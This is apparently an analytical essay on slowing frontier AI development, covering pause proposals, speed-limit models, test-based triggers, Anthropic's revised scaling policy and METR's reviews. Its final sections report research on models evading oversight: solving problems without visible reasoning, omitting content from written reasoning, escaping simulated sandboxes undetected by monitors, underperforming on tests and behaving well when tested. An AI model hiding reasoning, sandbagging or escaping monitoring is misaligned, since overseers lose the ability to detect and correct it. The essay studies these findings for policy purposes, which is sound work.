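Amodei considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

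Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough when nobody knows where the danger begins. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Driving more slowly would be an improvement, but the sensible choice is to stop. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not its rivals do the same.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's post about the letter. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed like this about its safety.

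Lifland thinks that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the US isn't that far ahead of China. He therefore wants US companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

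Whether a company should stop alone depends largely on how much delay this would cause. If the leader stopped, close rivals might still reach the same capabilities a few months later. The delay would be longer if the rivals had relied on copying the leader, or if the company's decision persuaded others to stop. Häggström's principle justifies even a short delay if the company has nothing better to offer. Amodei would reply that a careful company at the frontier can reduce the danger more by setting standards that others copy.

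Another objection is that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that short-term progress depends on growing investment, which would be hard to restart after a pause, so progress would then depend mainly on gradual improvements in chips. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people wouldn't forget about a technology this useful. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Their disagreement is partly about values, since wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

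Bostrom's warning that capabilities could jump after a pause applies especially to computing power. A company that doubled its stock of chips every year but couldn't use them for training would have four times as many after two years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this unused capacity "dry tinder". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position.

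This objection is strongest against a pause that restricts training but not the purchase of chips or research into better algorithms. It is weaker if companies spend the pause improving security and safety, because they would also resume with better protections. AI Futures has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard against a sudden race if an international deal collapsed. It considers this safeguard less important for a US-only slowdown, which couldn't last as long.

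### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator who wants to slow development without halting it has to decide how much growth to allow. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who may know less than the company developing a technology. The company may bear less of the loss than society does if the technology is harmful, and may get more than its share of the gain if it is beneficial.

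They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guarantee in the worst case. This is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as information arrives. The argument has four steps:

1. The regulator works out how it would scale up the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information. This plan specifies how far to go after each possible piece of news.
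2. The regulator turns the plan into a cap. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap, and faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes above.
3. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than the plan is worth.
4. The cap guarantees exactly this much. A company that always goes up to the cap follows the regulator's plan. A company that goes more slowly does so because it wants to keep its options open in case of bad news. Since the company is at least as willing to gamble as society, society gains from its restraint too.

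In the running example, a safe model is worth 1.2 and a dangerous one −0.8. Suppose the company receives the full gain but bears only half of the net loss. Society is better off without the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 60%, but the company would release it as long as that chance is below 75%.

At the example's 50% chance, a regulator who expects to learn nothing more would allow a full release, which guarantees an average of 0.2. If the company secretly knew whether the model was dangerous, it would hold back a dangerous one to avoid its own loss, and the average would rise to 0.6. If the regulator could find out by testing, it would set the cap at zero until the result came in and then allow only a safe model. That would guarantee 0.6 whatever the company knew, ignoring any benefit lost during the test. A better-informed regulator can therefore guarantee the public more,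 which is a good reason to put independent evaluators inside AI companies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep. Any other such policy would have to use the same cap and let the company reach it without an overall penalty. It could differ only by making further development cheaper for the company at some point below the cap. Once the company reached that point, the regulator would do better to remove this incentive, because without it the company might stop early. This matters because governments can't easily bind their successors.

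The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- There is one company, and it has no competitors at home or abroad.
- The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can scale it back down.
- The company always knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company never gains from a technology that it knows is bad for society.
- The regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the cap.

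The model's biggest limitation for AI policy is that it leaves out competitors, since competition is the main reason companies give for not slowing down alone. Another problem is that companies might profit from a use of AI they know is harmful, such as producing disinformation. In the model, an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy even if people can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safe, provided that making it safe gets no easier as the technology grows.

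The proof doesn't require the cap to cover all of AI. A regulator who had correctly identified the dangerous function could cap only that function and release the rest, which is the better plan in the running example. The result favours an adjustable cap over a tax, but not a uniform slowdown over targeted caution.

### Four ways to slow AI companies

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can use a single number to measure how far a technology has scaled up. A real regulator has to choose what to limit, and AI Futures proposed four options in August 2026.

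| Measure | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | Engineers can still make models more efficient, or prepare training data beforehand |
| Fixed shares | 70% of computing power goes to outside customers and 25% to open safety research | Companies may disguise capability research as something else |
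| Nine-month lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago can help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
| Risk ceiling | Companies keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk |

AI Futures would generally start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation. The government would then replace it with either the fixed shares or the lag, and move to the risk ceiling once assessors were ready.

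The fixed shares would leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Companies could still earn money from customers, which would partly address the fear that a slowdown would drive investors away. The safety research would be open because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. A company that had to publish its code and results would gain little by using this share for capabilities, since rivals would also benefit. But the company might keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. AI Futures therefore suggests starting the share for open safety research at about 5% and raising it as regulators learn what works.

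Leicht thinks limits on resources are fairly easy to game. For instance, an AI company could sell computing power to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and send the data back. AI Futures would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, but auditors would have to keep looking for new tricks like this.

AI Futures' own main criticism of fixed shares is that they add most of the extra time too early. Suppose that at full speed AI would take 12 months to go from useful to very capable, four more to match the best human experts and two more to become superhuman. A rule that halved the pace throughout would add 18 months, but 12 of them would come before AI was very capable and only two during the final step. AI Futures would prefer to spend most of the extra time near the end, when moving too fast is most dangerous and researchers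 can use more capable models to help with safety work.

A lag does better on this point because it has more effect when progress is fast. Researchers would have to use models one generation old if a new generation appeared every nine months, but about six generations old if one appeared every six weeks. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development might accept a lag, since they would expect it to have little effect. It would also give the public access to new models before companies could use them for AI research. AI Futures still thinks a well-run risk ceiling would allocate the extra time better.

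Under a risk ceiling, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's plans. A company could then move faster when it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer designs even if they were less efficient. In AI Futures' illustration, going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A risk ceiling might reduce that chance to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, while keeping the US ahead of China. By comparison, US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

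A monthly ceiling also lets total risk build up over a long slowdown. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling over time or limit the total risk.

By November, members of AI Futures were arguing against depending on safety assessments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, and that assessors would have to rely on judgement under strong pressure to approve. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover prefers blunter measures for now, such as a six-month lag or a cap on computing power for AI research.

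This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because AI Futures always expected the risk ceiling to need preparation. It does mean that much of the extra time will come early. That time is still valuable if companies use it to secure their systems and governments use it to train the assessors that a risk ceiling would need.

### Slowing only automated AI research

IFP uses the term "targeted pacing" for Fist and Khan's plan to slow only the riskiest automated AI research. The government would set thresholds beforehand, and nothing would slow down until a company exceeded one. IFP wants any preparations to meet five criteria:

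- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They are cheap, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
- They don't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

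This is a form of targeted caution, although it could slow all frontier development. It targets one internal use of AI, and customers could keep using existing models for everything else. AI Futures' nine-month lag is similar, but it would apply before anyone had shown that a threshold was near.

IFP argues that thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while in METR's simple model, AI does over 99% of research tasks by 2032. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. Someone who expects this can accept a threshold because they believe no company will reach it.

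Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore about preparing. For example, it wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The weakness of this approach is timing, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities kept growing exponentially. If a company could pass a threshold and reach much more dangerous capabilities within weeks, the government would need a response ready and the legal authority to use it.

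IFP particularly wants to avoid a ban on AI data centres, which it thinks politicians might adopt in haste if people became alarmed. Such a ban would slow AI research, but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems, including medicine and defence against cyberattacks. Research might not even be the first thing to slow, because a company that couldn't build more data centres could serve fewer customers and keep the same amount of computing power for research.

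A data-centre ban has two advantages over rules about how companies use their computers. Inspectors can see whether someone is building a data centre, and a ban limits the stock of unused chips that could allow a sudden leap in capabilities later. These advantages would matter most if companies or countries regularly broke more precise rules. Otherwise, a limit on the share of computing power used for capability research targets the danger much more closely.

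### Competition with China and enforcement

A common objection to slowing US companies is that China would take the lead. AI Futures puts the US lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. A slowdown of two to five months fits within that year, but a full year's slowdown would use all of it. The "many years" that Lifland thinks necessary would require an agreement with China or some other way to hold China back.

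Racing may not protect the lead either. AI Futures thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's spies, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If US companies slowed down and focused on security, their lead might be larger when it mattered most. That depends on them improving security during the slowdown, so it would make sense to require both. Amodei also wants tighter US export controls to slow China down, and thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

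Governments can enforce a slowdown more easily at home than abroad. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible. Larsen and Dean propose that a company record every job that runs on its AI chips and classify each one by whether it helps make models more capable. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

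The classification is the hardest part, because one experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also has a safety purpose. This makes the rule harder to evade but discourages some useful safety work. A government could instead measure capabilities directly and tighten the limits whenever models improved too quickly, but a company could then train its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by looking for signs of deliberate underperformance in the company's research.

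Whether governments sign an international agreement could depend on whether each country can check on the others, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is a promising thing to check because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models.

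A government could still hide a data centre, tamper with the monitoring equipment or interfere with the supply of parts. AI Futures therefore wants devices that monitor the connections between chips, and early measures to stop countries building up computing power outside any agreement. It also recommends preparing ways to convert data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. It expects that if countries agreed to a pause before these tools were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would also cut off many of the people who use AI for harmless work.

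## Setting the evidence that tightens or relaxes caution

Slowdowns and targeted restrictions both need triggers, which are test results or other observations that will tighten or relax them. Without triggers, a slowdown lasts until its supporters lose patience or power, regardless of what researchers have learned, and a targeted restriction keeps its original scope even if the model develops abilities it doesn't cover. Developers should choose the triggers before they run the tests, because a company that has spent heavily on a model can easily find reasons to discount bad results.

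The trigger also has to come well before the danger. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous skill doubles every four months, and a safeguard takes eight months to build. The developer has to start building it when the score reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If the score doubles every two months, the developer has to start at a sixteenth of that level, where a real warning is hard to tell from noise. Slower development would therefore make triggers easier to use.

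### What a test result can change

The developer in the running example thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, which puts the average chance of the 50-unit harm at 2%. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 dangerous and 100 safe models, 20 dangerous and 90 safe models would pass. A model that passes has a 20 in 110 chance of being dangerous, and its average chance of causing the harm falls to about 0.7%. A full release breaks even when that chance is 2.4%, so the developer should release the model, for an expected gain of 0.84 units.

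Of the 90 models the test flags, 80 are dangerous. A flag raises the average risk to about 3.6%. Releasing a flagged model would lose 0.58 on average, so the developer should hold it. Following the test is worth 0.46 overall, compared with 0.2 for releasing the model untested and 0.6 for knowing whether it is dangerous.

If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, 80 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones pass. A clean result then leaves the risk at about 1.9%, so the developer learns almost nothing. Following the test is worth 0.22, barely more than skipping it. The developer would announce in both cases that the model had passed, so a clean result tells the public little unless the developer also publishes the test's detection rate. Developers can estimate that rate by training models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural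 ones.

A good test can also settle disagreements. The last column of the table shows what probability a person must have assigned to the dangerous version before the test for the result to determine whether to release or hold the model.

| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a flag | Value of following the test | Prior beliefs for which the test decides |
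|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 16% to 87% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.44 | 25% to 92% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0.22 | 43% to 63% |

With the test in the top row, someone who initially puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should both release the model after a clean result and hold it after a flag. They can therefore agree on the trigger even though they disagree about the risk. With the test in the bottom row, both would ignore the result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

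Lifting the restriction on the dangerous function takes stronger evidence than releasing the rest of the model. The developer should lift it only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 6.7%. One clean result from the better test leaves that chance at 18%, and two independent clean results would lower it to 4.7%. The test that catches 20% of dangerous models would have to give 23 independent clean results, which repeating the same test would not provide.

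### Trading false alarms against missed dangers

A developer can make most tests stricter by lowering the score at which a model is flagged, which catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. In the example, stopping a safe model loses 1.2 units and releasing a dangerous one loses 0.8, so a stricter test is worthwhile only if it catches at least 1.5 percentage points more of the dangerous models for each extra point of false alarms. Moving from the 80% test to the 90% test adds ten points to both rates, so the stricter test is slightly worse. But a developer who gave the harm one and a half times its usual weight would prefer the stricter test, which would be worth 0.39 against 0.36 for the 80% test.

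The balance is very different when a flag withdraws only the dangerous function, because a false alarm then loses 0.12, while adding the function to a dangerous model loses 1.68. Accepting an extra point of false alarms is worthwhile if it means catching even a fourteenth of a point more of the dangerous models. Triggers for narrow restrictions can therefore be very sensitive, but a trigger that halts all frontier development can't be, because every false alarm would stop a great deal of harmless work and make people less willing to obey the next alarm.

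### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof affects the decision only when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer carries it, the model stays on hold until a test clears it, but if the regulator carries it, the developer can release the model until a test flags it.

Suppose half of all tests are inconclusive. Releasing by default is then worth 0.33 and holding by default 0.23, because an untested model in this example is still worth releasing on average. But this comparison ignores incentives. Companies that have to wait for clear evidence will pay for better tests, while those that can release without it have little reason to. Holding by default would be the better rule if it raised the share of conclusive tests from half to more than about 72%.

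The developer usually has the model, the records and the money for testing, which is a good reason to give it the burden of proof. The main argument for putting that burden on the regulator is the freedom of developers and users. A sensible compromise would require the developer to justify releasing a function that may do irreversible harm, and the regulator to justify restricting anything else.

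Both rules assume that someone could prove the point in question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure the danger. She worries that training may simply teach models to do well on tests of good behaviour. She thinks outside investigators should focus less on checking companies' claims and more on producing their own evidence, and should publish it so that other scientists can judge it. Until that happens, a company can appear to meet a burden of proof with a long document that no outsider could disprove.

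### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty over whole policies. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if it waits, the damage may already have happened. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarizes the report as arguing that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible.

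Researchers disagree about how much evidence a policy should need. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) want policy to draw on scientific understanding and to speed up the production of evidence. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

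In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is irreplaceable but warn against setting the standard too high. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. A high standard also favours action on harms that are easy to measure over harms that are new or hard to study. They argue that regulation should first aim to find out about the risks, and they list 15 goals that would help.

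The two groups recommend many of the same things and differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Casper and colleagues are right that it would be circular to demand proof of danger before requiring companies to reveal the information that might prove it. In the running example, replacing the test that catches 20% of dangerous models with the one that catches 80% is worth 0.24 units, so a rule requiring the better test would be worthwhile if its drawbacks came to less than that. But this argument supports rules that produce evidence much more strongly than it supports a general halt, which could lose the full 1.2 units of benefit from a safe model. A government should therefore expect to need better evidence before ordering a halt.

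### The first "if-then" policies

AI companies tried to escape the dilemma by promising how they would respond to evidence they didn't yet have. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge rapidly.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Similar frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

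The policy led to restrictions at least once, when Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in those protections, from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to raise its past assessment of the risk. A policy that tightens protections in response to evidence therefore also needs checks that those protections are running.

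On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that it did so because the industry hadn't reached the consensus about the risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as well. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review.

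The change damaged trust in promises of this kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Other critics object that the original policy never made the pause depend on what rivals did. In an October exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biology filters and the delay to Mythos.

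Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023. A company that will pause only if its competitors do should say so from the start, so that governments know they need another way to stop it. The revision shows that a trigger is weak when the company it binds can rewrite it, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was about to exceed a limit.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

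External review is supposed to make up for some of this weakness. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of these arguments.

The February 2026 report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there was no public sign that the model was automating a major field of research.

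In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk of harm from models that pursue goals nobody intended. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

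This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review's conclusion is still important for setting triggers. Good safeguards might keep working for the next model, but if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that isn't evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. A developer who relaxes a restriction because of a model's limited capabilities should apply that decision only to the model the reviewers examined and let it expire when the next one arrives.

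METR had much better access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October, Anthropic shared unreleased models' test scores and internal training measurements, and let METR question its researchers. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, especially for people who want development to slow down, but removing the evidence means that the public has to trust METR's judgement and other scientists can't check it. A government agency that could see everything would solve part of this problem, because it could act on evidence it couldn't publish.

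### Losing sight of what models are doing

Many triggers, such as OpenAI's rule of pausing after a severe alert, depend on monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that such monitoring was becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

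The Institute used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see this work. Recent models were also better at leaving specific things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

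In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

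These results show that a monitor raising no alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The models were following instructions, however, so the tests don't show how often a model would hide its reasoning or escape on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm, because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

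A fall in detection is especially harmful if nobody notices it. Suppose the developer in the running example believes its test catches 80% of dangerous models, but newer models have learned to behave well during tests and it now catches only 20%. After two clean results, the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 4.7% and adds the restricted function. The real chance is about 44%, so adding the function loses 0.67 units on average. METR (2026) raised a related concern that an earlier Anthropic model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results. A developer therefore needs a trigger for the test as well as for the model. If the test stops catching models with planted faults, its clean results should no longer count.

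### Signs that a trigger has failed

The clearest sign of failure is a threshold that moves when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and the policy went through four more versions between February and July. Frequent changes can reflect learning, since the first thresholds were partly guesses. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

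That was hard to settle by measurement. Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its own later analysis of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When a threshold lies inside a range that wide, the company can spend a long time truthfully denying that it has crossed it. Acting when the top of the range reaches the threshold would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

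Tests are also uninformative when every model gets the same result. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an early assessment using 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment rested partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated too, meaning that models did so well that the scores no longer separated them. A test that every model fails is just as uninformative. If a test flagged every model, safe or dangerous, a flag would leave the developer's risk estimate at its original 2%. Evaluators therefore have to start writing harder tests while the existing ones still separate models.

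A restriction can also last because nobody can lift it. This happens when the rule requires a proof of safety that no known method can supply, which is a danger for any limit that depends on measuring the chance of catastrophe, such as the monthly risk ceiling from AI Futures. It also happens when nobody has the authority or incentive to review the rule, because an official who lifts a restriction too early will be blamed for an accident, while few people will notice the benefits lost by keeping it. An expiry date works well when the harm is reversible. When the harm is irreversible, letting a restriction lapse through neglect could be disastrous, so it is better to require a named body to review the evidence by a fixed date and publish what result would have changed its decision.
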